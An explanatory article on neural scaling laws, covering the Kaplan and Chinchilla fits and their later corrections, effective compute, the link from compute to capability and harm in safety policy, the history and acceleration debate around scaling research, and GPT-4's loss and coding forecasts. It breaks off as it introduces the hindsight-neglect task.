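# Scaling laws as a foundation for AI safety strategy

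## What scaling laws say and how safety strategy came to rest on them

Neural scaling laws are formulas, fitted to experiments, that relate the size of an AI training run to the quality of the resulting model. For language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, the relation is unusually regular. As developers use more parameters, text and computation, the model's average error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve, which engineers can extend to predict the error of a model nobody has built yet. Researchers published the best-known versions in 2020 and 2022, and developers used them to plan expensive training runs. People concerned with the dangers of advanced AI reasoned that if the amount of computation indicates roughly how good a model will be, it may also indicate when to test the model for dangerous abilities, which models a law should cover, and how long it will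 be before much more powerful systems arrive. Company safety policies, legislation and forecasts all came to include that assumption in some form.

Scaling laws, however, describe a model's error in predicting text, which is not a safety concern in itself. Their use in safety strategy depends on how well forecasts of this error can predict what a model will be able to do and what harm could follow.

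### Loss, parameters, tokens and compute

A language model handles text in tokens, which are short words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large body of text and measured in nats. A model that gave the right token a probability of 1 every time would have a loss of zero, but no model can achieve this on ordinary text, which is partly unpredictable. A loss of 2 nats means that the geometric average of the probabilities the model gave to the right tokens was about 13.5 percent.

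Three quantities describe the size of a training run. The parameters, N in number, are the numerical values inside the model that training adjusts; GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion. D is the number of tokens the model trains on. Training compute, C, is the total number of arithmetic operations, counted in floating-point operations or FLOP. A simple approximation ties the three together:

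C ≈ 6ND

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Processing the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameter to reduce the error takes about four more. The approximation leaves out some smaller amounts of computation, such as the part that grows with the length of the text the model considers at once. Anyone who knows the planned model size and amount of text can use it to estimate C before training starts.

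### Two laws and a disagreement

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, were not the first to notice such regularities, but they measured them over a very wide range. The team, most of it at OpenAI, trained transformers, the neural network design on which modern language models rest. The models had anywhere from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and the training sets ran from 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. Loss followed a power law in each of the three quantities, provided the other two were not holding the model back:

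- for parameters, L = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076
- for tokens, L = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095
- for compute, L = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050, where C is in petaflop/s-days (8.64 × 10^19 FLOP each) and the developer divides it between model and data in the best way

In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor, so the curve is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The exponents here are small, so doubling the parameters reduces the loss by only 5%, and using ten times the compute reduces it by 11%. The trend continued in later models at much larger scale. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), which collects published exponents, lists one such fit with an exponent of 0.048.

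Since C ≈ 6ND, a developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a bigger model only by using less text. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of any new compute should go into model size, with the best size N growing as C^0.73 and the best amount of text D only as C^0.27.

Two years later a group at DeepMind came to a different answer. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best division of compute in three ways. They trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. They fixed nine compute budgets, varied the model size within each, and looked for the bottom of the resulting valley. Finally they fitted a single formula to all the results:

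L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss an ideal predictor would still have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by having a finite model, and the third is the loss added by training it on finite data. Minimising the total for a fixed amount of compute C gives a best model size that grows as C^(β/(α+β)), so when α and β are nearly equal, model and data should grow at nearly the same rate. The three methods gave exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 for model size, compared with 0.73 from Kaplan and colleagues.

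Hoffmann and colleagues then tested the result directly by training Chinchilla, the model the law is named after, with the same compute as Gopher, DeepMind's largest model. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, about one per parameter. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. It scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0 percent for Gopher.

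Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning-rate schedule, a plausible explanation that turned out to be mostly wrong. The learning rate sets how large an adjustment the model makes at each step, and developers usually lower it as training proceeds. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every run, so readings taken partway through made short training look worse than it was. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the earlier experiment and corrected it one piece at a time over more than 900 training runs. Their reproduction began with an exponent of about 0.85, close to the 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues had before a correction for batch size lowered it to 0.73. Counting the computation in the model's last layer lowered the reproduced exponent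 to 0.70. Shortening the warm-up period at the start of training, which had been far too long for small models, lowered it to 0.60. Matching the learning-rate schedule to each run lowered it only to 0.57. When they instead kept the learning rate constant and tuned the optimizer settings for each model size, the exponent was 0.50 to 0.52.

In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) attribute the discrepancy mostly to how parameters were counted. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the embedding parameters, the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers. These are a negligible share of a very large model, but half the total in a model with about ten million other parameters. Pearce and Song assumed the Chinchilla formula was correct, simulated models in the size range of 2020, left out the embeddings, and recovered an exponent close to Kaplan's, between 0.74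 and 0.78. When embeddings are left out, the true relation is not a power law, but a short stretch of it looks like one. This is a problem for extrapolation, because a straight line that fit well over several orders of magnitude was still misleading beyond them.

The Chinchilla formula needed repair as well. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, had no access to the original data, so they recovered 240 training runs from a published chart by reading the position and colour of each dot. The published constants fitted those points badly. They also implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on 20. There were two causes: the fitting program had stopped before it finished, as the DeepMind authors confirmed, and the printed constants had lost too many digits to rounding. The re-fit reads:

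L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The corrected fit gives roughly 20 tokens per parameter, which agrees with the other two methods of 2022. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that the models' parameter counts were also ambiguous by up to 15.2 percent, but that the ratio barely changes whichever count is used. The ratio did change when errors added a constant to every model's count or distorted the counts of small and large models differently. Leaving out the embeddings is an error of this kind.

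### A worked example

Chinchilla has N = 70 billion parameters and was trained on D = 1.4 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12), or 5.88 × 10^23 FLOP. In the re-fitted formula, the model-size term is 0.081 and the data term is 0.075. Adding these to the floor of 1.817 gives a predicted loss of 1.974. If compute increases tenfold and parameters and tokens grow in equal proportion, each grows by a factor of 3.16, the square root of ten.

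| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Loss, 2024 re-fit | Loss, original constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.88 × 10^23 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.974 | 1.921 |
| 5.88 × 10^24 | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.921 | 1.854 |
| 5.88 × 10^25 | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.886 | 1.806 |

The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.053, less than 3 percent, and raises the typical probability of the right token from 13.9 percent to 14.6 percent. The change is tiny for a training run that costs about ten times as much, but it is very regular, because each tenfold increase removes about a third of the loss that remains above the floor.

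The original constants give a loss of 1.921 for the 70-billion-parameter model, exactly what the re-fit gives for a model trained with ten times the compute. Two fits to largely the same experiments can therefore differ by as much as the loss would change with a tenfold increase in compute, even though they agree closely on the shape of the curve. The older law, from Kaplan and colleagues, has no floor and predicts that the same tenfold increase would reduce the loss by 11 percent. Kaplan and colleagues knew that their trends had to level off eventually. They calculated that their own equations would contradict each other at around 10^4 petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of ten. Chinchilla's training run used about 6,800.

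### What the laws take for granted

A scaling law describes how a model's loss changes as a developer scales up one training recipe, using the same kind of data throughout. Kaplan and colleagues noted that their constants depend on how text is split into tokens and have no fundamental meaning, so a loss of 1.9 on one collection of text is not comparable with 1.9 on another. The trend is more consistent across collections than the loss itself. As their models' loss on the training text fell, their loss on books and Wikipedia fell with it, and the gap stayed roughly constant. All the runs behind the Chinchilla law used less than one pass through the data, so they did not test what happens when a developer runs short of text and repeats it.

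The method must also stay the same, because a new architecture or a better optimizer shifts the curve. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the familiar ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for minimising training loss at a fixed training budget. A company that expects heavy use may prefer a smaller model trained for longer, since it is cheaper to run.

Extrapolating the laws also assumes that nothing changes qualitatively beyond the measured range, and little theory supports that assumption. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that without a theory it was hard to determine when their laws could be trusted, and *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) still lists what causes the power laws and when they fail among the field's open problems. The textbook treatment in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a scaling law as a local empirical model, not a universal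 theorem. Researchers also disagree about the right formula. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports curvature where a pure power law would give a straight line, and proposes replacing the Chinchilla formula with a more flexible fit. *Skaling* (2026) combines the Kaplan and Chinchilla forms. Under the combined form, the best ratio of tokens to parameters moves further from the Chinchilla ratio as scale increases. At the scale of the largest current runs, the two ratios differ a hundredfold, which at equal compute means a tenfold difference in model size.

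Scaling laws still work well when their assumptions hold. Marin's *About Delphi* describes a family of openly released models trained on a single recipe. The team used its smaller models to preregister a forecast of the final loss for a 25-billion-parameter model trained with 10^23 FLOP. The forecast took 300 times less compute than the run and was within 0.2 percent of the actual loss. For a loss near 2, that is an error of about 0.004, less than a tenth of the change from one tenfold step in the worked example.

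### Effective compute

Training methods change quickly, so raw FLOP counts from different years are hard to compare. The usual correction is effective compute, the amount of compute an older method would have needed to reach the same performance. For example, if a new technique uses 10^24 FLOP to reach a loss that last year's technique would have needed 3 × 10^24 FLOP to reach, the new run's effective compute is 3 × 10^24 FLOP by last year's standard.

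*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) adds algorithmic progress to a scaling law by letting effective parameters and effective data grow over time. It estimates from past models that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved roughly every eight months. At that pace, two years of better methods have the same effect as an eightfold increase in compute, even if the hardware doesn't change.

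However, no single multiplier holds at every scale. Porian and colleagues found that shorter warm-up and better-tuned settings cut the loss substantially for small models but only marginally for larger ones, whereas lowering the learning rate over the course of training helped both. Measuring these improvements only on small models would have overstated some of their benefits at larger scales. The switch from Kaplan's allocation to Chinchilla's is also an algorithmic improvement, and in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), the compute it saves varies with the budget. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation by AI, still uses effective compute, while acknowledging that the concept reduces progress to one dimension and does not distinguish making existing abilities cheaper from reaching new ones. One of its reasons for keeping the concept is that major AI labs use it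 in their strategic planning.

### From compute to harm

A safety use of scaling laws needs more than a curve for loss. It needs four things to be true together:

1. Compute predicts loss.
2. Loss predicts capability, meaning what the model can do on tasks people care about.
3. Capability predicts possible harm.
4. The prediction comes early enough to act on.

Kaplan, Hoffmann and their colleagues measured only the first link. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends the use of compute in regulation, but it sets out the first three links in nearly these terms and calls compute a "very crude proxy for risk" because none of the correlations is perfect. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise treats capability as an imperfect guide to risk and compute as a more indirect one.

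The second link, between loss and ability, was in doubt from the start. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvement in loss might hide what look like qualitative changes in ability, just as steady economic growth doesn't show which inventions produced it. Chinchilla is a small example of how loosely the two can be connected. A group of 73 forecasters had predicted that the best MMLU score in June 2023 would be 63.4 percent, and Chinchilla exceeded that in the spring of 2022. It did better than Gopher on 51 of the 57 subjects, worse on four, including college mathematics and formal logic, and the same on two. Its unprompted output was about as toxic as Gopher's, although its loss was lower. Improvements made after pretraining loosen the link further, because the standard laws cover only pretraining. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that these improvements can be equivalent to a 5-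 to 20-fold increase in training compute.

The harm a model can cause depends partly on conditions that its training run does not determine. For example, the danger from a model that can find flaws in software depends on how many people want to misuse it, how skilled they are, and whether defenders have the same tool and have already used it.

Compute has a clear advantage over other measures in timing, because a developer can estimate it with the approximation C ≈ 6ND before training begins but can test a model's abilities only once the model exists. Heim and Koessler emphasize this advantage because it allows precautions during training, such as stronger security against theft of the model. They conclude that compute should serve as a first filter to select models for closer study, and that the choice of safeguards should be based on evaluations of the model itself. This requires little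 of the chain, since a filter can work with loose correlations as long as it misses few dangerous models. Predicting how much further a company can scale before a specific ability appears requires the first two links to be tight, and forecasting the year in which AI will transform the economy requires them to hold over many orders of magnitude that nobody has measured.

Scaling laws have successfully informed a safety practice only if people built the practice on the finding, rather than adding the finding later to support a decision made on other grounds. Citations alone are little evidence of this, though they are easy to find in documents on AI safety. The practice must also differ from what people would have done anyway, which is hard to show because compute has attractions unrelated to scaling laws: it is easy to count, outsiders can verify it, and it tracks how much money a developer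 has. Finally, the particular link on which the practice relies must have held up.

Engineers' own use of the laws shows that these tests can give different results. Developers built on the finding, and scaling laws are now essential for planning large runs, according to Stanford HAI's *New Approach to Scaling Laws Could Change How AI Models Are Trained*. Developers also acted differently because of it. Porian and colleagues credit the 2020 law with influencing the size of GPT-3 and several later models, and by 2022 Microsoft and Nvidia had trained a model with 530 billion parameters on only 270 billion tokens. But those developers relied on the exponent for dividing compute between model size and data, and that exponent was wrong. Pearce and Song write that "vast amounts of compute" were spent inefficiently as a result, even though loss kept falling with scale in those years much as Kaplan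 and colleagues had predicted.

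## Who discovered scaling laws, and what safety-motivated researchers changed

The 2020 law that led developers to train oversized models came from a team that worked on AI safety. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the paper with others, later left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They describe their scaling research as part of an effort to make AI safe. Some critics think it did more than almost anything else to speed up AI before anyone knew how to control it. Both sides credit the team with a great deal, although other researchers had found much of the pattern first.

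### Learning curves before 2020

The idea of predicting a large training run from small ones goes back at least to Bell Laboratories. *Learning Curves* (Cortes, Jackel and colleagues, 1993) described a way to identify poor classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, without training them on a whole database. The method estimated how quickly a classifier's error would fall with more data and where it would level off. A laboratory could then save its computing time for the most promising candidates, which is still the main engineering use of scaling laws.

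Theorists of that period also derived power laws in the number of training examples, usually with exponents of −0.5 or −1. Real systems improved much more slowly. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) measured learning curves at Baidu, the Chinese search company, for machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They took leading models in each field and cut the training data into subsets that roughly doubled in size, starting from as little as a thousandth of the total. For each subset, they searched for the model size that performed best on data not used in training. The project used about 50 years of computing time on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train neural networks.

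Error followed a power law in all four fields, with exponents between −0.07 and −0.35. At −0.35, halving the error takes about 7 times as much data, and at −0.07 it takes about 20,000 times as much. The theoretical exponent of −0.5 would require only four times as much. Better architectures lowered the curve without making it steeper. The power law did not hold for models with very little data, which did little better than guess. Hestness and colleagues also expected the error to level off once there was enough data.

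Their motive was commercial. Improvements in architecture depended on what they called "unreliable epiphany", whereas a company could decide to collect more data and buy more computers. With a reliable curve, the company could predict what a given product improvement would cost.

Hestness and colleagues also noticed power laws in other people's earlier results. One came from a 2001 experiment in which Michele Banko and Eric Brill trained language programs on parts of a billion-word collection. Another came from Deep Speech 2, a 2016 Baidu speech recogniser whose word errors fell along a power law as its training data grew. Dario Amodei was the first-named author of the Deep Speech 2 paper.

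Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, had joined Baidu in late 2014 after a career in biophysics. In *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he recalled being asked to build the best speech recogniser he could, with plenty of data and GPUs. As he added layers and data and trained for longer, the results improved consistently. He called this "beginner's luck" and at first assumed it was peculiar to speech. Ilya Sutskever, who was about to co-found OpenAI, then told him that the models "just want to learn", and over the next few years Amodei saw the same pattern in robotics and in the video game Dota.

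Amodei's recollections are weak evidence about who saw what first. He told Lex Fridman, in *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, that he "didn't measure things precisely in those days", and that he saw the potential of language in 2017, from early GPT-1 results. He told a16z, a venture capital firm, that GPT-2 gave him confidence in scaling in 2019. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he described the future Anthropic founders as "among the first to recognize" scaling laws. But he told Fridman that Sutskever may have believed in scaling before anyone else, and that the computer scientist Rich Sutton and the pseudonymous essayist Gwern had reached similar views.

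At OpenAI, Amodei and Danny Hernandez first measured how fast the field's use of compute was growing. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a total increase of more than 300,000-fold. Moore's law, with a doubling every two years, would have given a sevenfold increase. OpenAI concluded that it was worth preparing for systems far more capable than those of the day. Data up to 2022 give a longer doubling time of 5.7 months.

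*AI and compute* tracked the growth of compute over time but did not measure what each increase achieved, so it contained no scaling law. Garfinkel pointed out in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* that the same trend can therefore support opposite forecasts. OpenAI's Greg Brockman used it to argue that general AI might be near. But if several years of progress had required a 300,000-fold increase in compute, each doubling had achieved less than people thought, and progress might slow once compute could no longer grow so fast. To choose between these readings, researchers needed to know how performance depended on compute.

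Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues came close to an answer in September 2019 with *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, which predicted error from model size and data size together. Earlier work had shown that larger networks did better but had not quantified the improvement. The US National Science Foundation and the Air Force partly funded the group, which had no part in OpenAI's project.

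Kaplan and colleagues published four months later, adding the law for compute, and got most of the attention. A year later, Hutter (2021), in the DeepMind paper *Learning Curve Theory*, described the recent scaling-law papers as "most notably by OpenAI".

### Why a safety team worked on scaling

In a recorded conversation among Anthropic's co-founders, one recalls that the scaling work belonged to the safety team that Amodei had started at OpenAI. The team thought that forecasting AI trends would help persuade people to take safety seriously. It also hoped to teach language models human values through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's answers and developers train the model to produce answers that people prefer. The models of the time were not capable enough for this, which one founder calls "the whole reason" for making them bigger.

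The founders were speaking years later and had a company to defend, but the order of events supports their account of human feedback. Amodei, Paul Christiano and others published the method in 2017, after testing it on video games and simulated robots. Christiano tried it on a language model that year but found the results too poor to pursue. In 2019, still before GPT-3, his OpenAI colleagues completed a first version on a better model.

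Safety was one of several motives. The journalist Karen Hao, who wrote a history of OpenAI, reports that Amodei wanted GPT-3 to be as large as possible so that OpenAI would gain a lead over its competitors and could use it to make the model safe before release. Sutskever wanted to test his belief in scale, Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile, and Sam Altman, who ran OpenAI, favoured the biggest bet available. Some of them would have pushed for larger models even without a safety team.

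### How much later it would have happened

The safety team had different effects on the discovery of scaling laws, the spending based on them and their publication. The estimates below are rough because nobody can observe what would have happened without the team.

Safety-motivated researchers did little to speed up the basic discovery. Hestness and colleagues at Baidu had published the pattern for data two years before Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, and Rosenfeld's group had added model size. The Baidu result was not wholly independent of Amodei, who had worked on speech recognition there, but he was building a product at the time. The law for compute was newer, but someone else would probably have measured it within a year or so. Three groups had published on the subject in about 25 months, and other large laboratories could have trained the models in the OpenAI experiments, which were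 no larger than GPT-2.

GPT-3 is a harder case. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) credits its founding team with leading the effort to train the model, which it says was "justified in part by" the scaling laws. GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2. According to Hao, Amodei wanted to train it on all ten thousand GPUs of a new Microsoft supercomputer, when researchers still considered a few dozen chips large scale, and many of his colleagues doubted it would work. Google had invented the transformer and had ample computing power, but its leaders did not commit to a single giant model until ChatGPT's success alarmed them in late 2022.

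Other companies were not held back by a lack of compute. The largest system in OpenAI's 2018 chart, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, used more than 1,000 petaflop/s-days of training compute. GPT-3 used about 3,600, so DeepMind had come within a factor of four of it by 2017. OpenAI contributed the decision to use that much compute to predict text, and the scaling laws made that decision easier to defend.

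Rivals followed fairly quickly. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* dates the first model better than GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher, to December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3. Meta took 23 months to release OPT-175B, the first openly available replication that was as good as GPT-3. Seven months is a short time to organise and train a model of Gopher's size, so DeepMind must already have had most of the skills and equipment. But Hao reports that DeepMind put more resources into language models because of GPT-3. If so, we can infer from the seven months how fast DeepMind could copy a success, but little about when it would have tried on its own. A delay of one to two years without the safety team seems plausible. It could have been much shorter if Sutskever had won the argument inside OpenAI by himself, or longer if every company had waited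 for someone else to prove the expense worthwhile.

Publishing the scaling laws paper probably mattered less than GPT-3 itself. OpenAI opened the model to outside developers in June 2020, and anyone who used it could see what scale had achieved. Researchers also spread ideas when they changed labs. Geoffrey Irving, who had led safety research at OpenAI, joined DeepMind in October 2019 and soon circulated a memo there in favour of scaling up language models, before Kaplan and colleagues had published anything. Keeping the paper secret might have delayed competitors by a few months, and keeping the details of GPT-3 secret as well might have delayed them by up to a year.

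Irving's move complicates both sides' arguments, though. It suggests that secrecy would have achieved little, but it was a safety researcher who took the idea to a competitor. The three delays also overlap, so adding them would exaggerate the total.

Anthropic later adopted a more cautious publication policy, writing in 2023 that it generally does not publish work on improving capabilities because it does not want to speed up progress. Its founders had not applied that rule to scaling laws or GPT-3 while at OpenAI. Anthropic also said it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, held it back from public release, and used it for safety research.

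### The argument about acceleration

Anthropic begins its defence of working at the frontier with a forecast. *Core views* presents rapid progress as a predictable result of growing compute, and treats the possibility of very powerful AI within a decade as a reason to prepare. Kaplan gave the US Senate nearly the same account in a written statement, under the heading of AI safety risks. Safety advocates could now show scaling laws to lawmakers, much as the OpenAI team had hoped.

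Scaling laws were less informative than this suggests, because Anthropic inferred "general improvements in capabilities" from lower loss, and the laws do not measure capabilities. Amodei was more careful when he spoke with Patel, saying that loss is sometimes predictable to several significant figures but that specific abilities are "very hard to predict". He compared this to the difference between predicting average weather and predicting the weather on one day. When he worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3, he could not tell in advance when a model would learn arithmetic or programming. Lawmakers could learn from such a forecast that AI would improve a great deal, but not which dangerous ability would come first or when.

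The other part of the defence is that safety researchers need access to the strongest models. Anthropic argues that the worst problems may appear only in systems close to human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. One is debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides so that a person can judge a question too hard to answer alone. Christiano's experience supports this claim, since he had expected methods like debate to start giving interesting results with a mid-sized version of GPT-3 and later concluded that he had been wrong by a factor of about 100 in scale. Anthropic admits that staying close to the frontier can also speed up the deployment of dangerous technology.

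Remmelt Ellen, who has supported research teams at AI Safety Camp, a training programme, thinks this was a bad trade. He argues that Amodei's circle did capabilities research under a safety label: they increased compute by a factor of 10,000 in three years, told competitors how to do the same, and then founded a company to compete with OpenAI. He thinks the safety benefits were small because most of the resulting work made chatbots better behaved, which customers and regulators would have demanded anyway. He guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and that Amodei's circle removed most of the obstacles. Hao also rejects the claim that somebody else would soon have done the same. She concludes that other companies in both Silicon Valley and China did not put unlimited sums into scaling until they saw from ChatGPT that there was a market.

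A common reply is that slower scaling would have created what OpenAI staff called a hardware overhang. Chips would have kept improving, so whoever eventually scaled up could have jumped much further at once. Society would then have had less experience with intermediate systems and less time to react. Christiano believes this effect was real and outweighed the extra safety research a slower start would have allowed. Ellen answers that buying more chips leads manufacturers to build more factories, so scaling early also increases the hardware available later, and that any company in a race could use the same excuse.

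Christiano also comes closest to the view that the effect was small in either direction. He thinks the pace of AI depends more on underlying conditions, such as the price of chips and the number of capable researchers, than on any single decision. He has guessed that his own work on human feedback and early language models sped up powerful AI by perhaps a few days. Even so, he thinks safety-motivated people can be criticized more seriously for training language models than for inventing RLHF.

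The best numerical exchange on the subject concerns ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Oliver Habryka, a critic of safety researchers' work at AI companies, estimated that it had increased investment in AI by about $10 billion, in a year when he put total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion. Christiano was willing to accept that figure and estimated that the release had brought general AI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected more of the new money to go directly towards general AI and because Microsoft and Google had begun to race each other.

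That seems inconsistent with a claim of several years, but Ellen was estimating when a particular product would have appeared, while Christiano and Habryka were estimating when general AI would arrive. Delaying GPT-3 by two years would not necessarily have delayed everything after it by two years, since latecomers would have had cheaper chips and could have caught up. The real disagreement behind the overhang argument is about how much of the delay would have lasted, and none of the three has measured that.

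If scaling was bound to happen at about the same time anyway, Anthropic's founders deserve little blame for speeding it up, but they also deserve little credit for the forecasting tool, which would have arrived about as soon without them. They could still claim credit for what they did with their position at the frontier. In the founders' conversation, Anthropic's staff recall that in late 2022 Amodei and Christiano discussed a cap on scaling, an idea that developed into the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, though whether that policy made AI safer is a separate question.

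Better evidence is mostly in company archives. Budget requests at Google and DeepMind would show whether anyone there had set aside chips for a language model of GPT-3's size before May 2020. The case for inevitability would be much stronger if DeepMind had already committed to Gopher by then, whereas approval only after GPT-3 would make the charge of acceleration much stronger. To support the claim that scaling laws gave useful warning, Anthropic could point to dated decisions, such as a security measure or a round of testing that began earlier because of a forecast. If most safety research on smaller models carries over to larger ones, a slower path would have given researchers useful years. Christiano's hundredfold error is one piece of evidence that some of that research would not have carried over.

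## GPT-4: predicting a model before training it

When Amodei worked on GPT-3, he could not tell in advance when a model would learn to program. OpenAI tried to do better with GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts OpenAI made from much smaller models, one of GPT-4's loss and one of its success on programming problems.

OpenAI made forecasts mainly because GPT-4's training run was too large for engineers to tune the model's settings in the usual way, by trying many versions. The company needed methods that behaved the same way at every scale, so that it could tune small models and trust the results for the large one. On its launch page, OpenAI wrote that it had rebuilt its training software over two years, used GPT-3.5 as a first test run and fixed the bugs it found. GPT-4 then became its first large model whose training performance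 it could accurately predict ahead of time. This took deliberate engineering, because a bug or a badly chosen setting can change the training recipe as the model grows.

### The loss forecast

OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor:

L(C) = aC^b + c

C is training compute, and b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows. The constant c is the irreducible loss, like E in the Chinchilla formula. The Chinchilla formula takes this same form when a developer splits compute optimally between model size and data, because the terms for each then fall as the same power of compute.

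The floor makes a large difference over a long extrapolation. In an invented example that measures compute as a fraction of GPT-4's, let a = 0.5, b = −0.15 and the floor c = 1. The loss is 4.97 for a model with a millionth of the compute, 2.99 for one with a ten-thousandth, and 1.50 for the full model. A pure power law drawn through the first two points would predict 1.08 for the full model. The floor is hard to estimate because the small models' losses are still far above it.

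OpenAI fitted its scaling law to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. (The technical report's phrase, "at most 10,000x less compute", could also mean at least a ten-thousandth, but the launch page describes models with 10,000 times less.) OpenAI measured loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results.

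OpenAI described the forecast as highly accurate but gave no figure for the error. It published a chart in which a curve fitted only to the small models predicts GPT-4's loss, with compute scaled so that GPT-4 equals 1. Outsiders cannot redo the calculation because OpenAI did not publish the fitted constants and withheld GPT-4's size and training compute, citing competition and safety. Marin's later forecast is much easier to check, although it extrapolated by a factor of only 300.

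### The coding forecast

HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems. For each one a model writes a short function in the Python language, and automatic tests check whether the function works. The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts that succeed. Using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, OpenAI fitted this relation:

−E_P[log(pass_rate(C))] = α·C^(−k)

E_P is an average over a set P of problems, and α and k are positive constants. To get the left-hand side, OpenAI took the logarithm of the pass rate on each problem, averaged the logarithms and reversed the sign. Small models fail most of the time, and an ordinary average barely changes when their pass rate rises from 0.1 to 1 percent. On a logarithmic scale, that improvement counts as much as one from 10 to 100 percent. The measure also resembles loss, but uses the probability of solving a problem instead of the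 probability of the right token. Averaging helps because models sometimes get worse at an individual problem as they grow.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model with a thousandth of GPT-4's compute has a typical pass rate of 1 percent, which makes the left-hand side 4.61. If each tenfold increase in compute cuts it by 30 percent, it falls to 3.22, then 2.26, then 1.58, and the typical pass rate rises to 4, 10 and 21 percent. A developer can therefore predict a useful level of skill while the small models still fail 99 times out of 100.

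The method does not work for a problem that the small models never solve, because zero has no logarithm, so OpenAI used only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once in a large number of attempts. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It registered its predictions before training finished, using only information from before training began.

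The chart in the technical report covers the third-easiest group, for which OpenAI called its prediction very accurate. OpenAI wrote that its predictions for four of the other groups were almost as accurate. The exception was the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted. OpenAI did not explain the miss, but one possible cause is that the coding formula, unlike the one for loss, has no floor. It implies that failures on easy problems will keep shrinking towards zero, which will not happen if some failures have causes that compute does not remove, such as an ambiguous instruction. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) fits a similar relation with a floor. In tests on existing models, that relation gave useful forecasts only from models within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute. OpenAI reported success over a factor of 1,000,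 on a different benchmark.

The 15 excluded problems matter more for safety than the inaccurate prediction for the easy ones, because a new dangerous ability might well resemble them, with smaller models failing every time. OpenAI hypothesised that its relation held for every problem in HumanEval, but it could not estimate very low pass rates well enough to check this.

The forecast also did not cover GPT-4's published HumanEval score of 67.0 percent (GPT-3.5 scored 48.1 percent). That score is an ordinary average, which cannot be calculated from the average of logarithms that was forecast. For example, a model that solves each of two problems 10 percent of the time has the same average logarithm as one that solves the first 1 percent of the time and the second every time, but their ordinary averages are 10 percent and 50.5 percent.

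OpenAI gave no forecasts for the exams it used to advertise GPT-4, and the gains over GPT-3.5 on those exams varied in ways that nobody could have predicted from a loss curve. Scores rose from around the 10th percentile to the 90th on a simulated bar exam, and from 1 to 4 out of 5 in AP Calculus BC, an advanced school course, but stayed at 2 out of 5 in AP English Literature. Without image input, scores rose from 30 to 48 out of 150 on the AMC 12, a school mathematics contest, but stayed at 36 on the AMC 10, the version for younger students.

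### Hindsight neglect

OpenAI included a counter-example, a task called hindsight neglect. It was one of the winners of the Inverse Scaling Prize, a competition to find tasks on which language models get worse as they get larger. The model reads about a bet and has to answer whether the person was right to take it. A bet with an even chance of winning $100 or losing $10 gains $45 on average, so the person was right to take it even if they lost.

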